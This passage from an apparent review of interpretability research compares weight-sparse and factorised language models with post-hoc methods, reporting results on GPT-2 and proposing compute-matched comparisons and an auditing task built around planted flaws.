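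Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.002, this recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it everywhere else should recover very little. The researchers required at least 75% recovery where the rule applies and at most 25% elsewhere, and they repeated the test on ten new samples of text.

By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model were reliably interpretable. In a pair of models with the same architecture, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for the ordinary one. Sparsity clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short description. Judging single weights also puts ordinary models at a disadvantage, because post-hoc methods look for features spread over many weights.

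### Can sparsity come after training?

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to explain an ordinary model with a sparse one. They trained the sparse model alongside an already trained four-layer transformer, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second edit, concerning whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

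These two examples were selected, so they show only that the idea can work. The bridges also translate only approximately because, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues point out, each one is a kind of sparse autoencoder. Sparse models were supposed to avoid this problem.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) directly replace a finished model's weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, chosen so that hAB is close to hW for typical activations h. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates.

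They did this for all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small and trained a sparse model from scratch for comparison. Both models had 26.8 million nonzero weights in those matrices.

| Model | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Factorised GPT-2 | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Factorised and fine-tuned | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse from the start | 2,884 million | 3.45 |

The factorised model matched the sparse one with under 1% of the tokens, not counting those OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Leaving those out is reasonable for someone studying an existing model, but not for someone deciding which kind of model to train.

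On two of four tasks, the models had circuits of broadly similar size. On the other two, removing the supposed circuit from the sparse model barely affected its performance, possibly because this model, which was trained only briefly, couldn't do those tasks in the first place. The sparse model was also far less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest models, keeping about 32% of its weights instead of 0.1%.

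Post-hoc methods have a clear advantage in scale. Yan and colleagues also factorised a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model. The resulting circuits had fewer connections than a transcoder's at the same fidelity. But fewer connections don't guarantee meaningful units, and the researchers warn against assuming that each unit has one meaning.

Deleting weights from a finished network doesn't seem to make it easier to interpret. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), pruned vision transformers had more modular weights than the original but slightly larger circuits. Pruning keeps the neurons the network already has, whereas factorising creates new units and training with sparse weights lets different neurons develop.

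### What would a fair comparison look like?

Two recent surveys describe both scale and evaluation as unsolved problems. Gao, Meng and colleagues, in their survey of intrinsically interpretable language models, write that researchers have tested most designs only at small or moderate scale. Larger models could have memory problems and train unstably. They warn that common measures such as sparsity and modularity don't reliably show whether people can understand a model. They see built-in and post-hoc interpretability as complementary, with post-hoc tools used to check whether a built-in design works as claimed.

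Barez and colleagues cover both approaches in their review of mechanistic interpretability and list evaluation and scalability among the field's open problems. They propose a common framework for judging claims about how a model works internally. They are also unsure whether current methods are good enough to catch dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.

A fair comparison would start with equal compute. Matching models on loss, as OpenAI's researchers did, isolates the effect of sparsity but leaves out the extra compute needed to train a sparse model. If a sparse model takes 100 times as much compute to train as an ordinary one with the same loss, researchers using the ordinary model should get the remaining 99% of the compute for a better model, a larger transcoder or more analysis. The comparison should also include the compute needed to run the models, because a slow design needs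 more every time someone uses it.

If a bottleneck model is trained with a million concept labels, the ordinary network it is compared with should also get them, either as extra training targets or for training its probes. Otherwise, the bottleneck model's better result may come from the labels rather than the bottleneck, as most of its apparent gain on knee x-rays probably did.

Finally, both approaches need to be tested on the same task. Cosine similarities, circuit sizes and word-cloud guesses can't settle which approach is more useful, because they measure different things. One suitable task would be to find and repair a planted flaw, such as a classifier's reliance on the background to identify certain birds. Auditors would get a fixed amount of time with each model, and experimenters would measure how often the auditors found the flaw, how well they fixed it, and what else the repair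 changed. Some models should have no planted flaw, to show how often each approach leads auditors to report one that isn't there.
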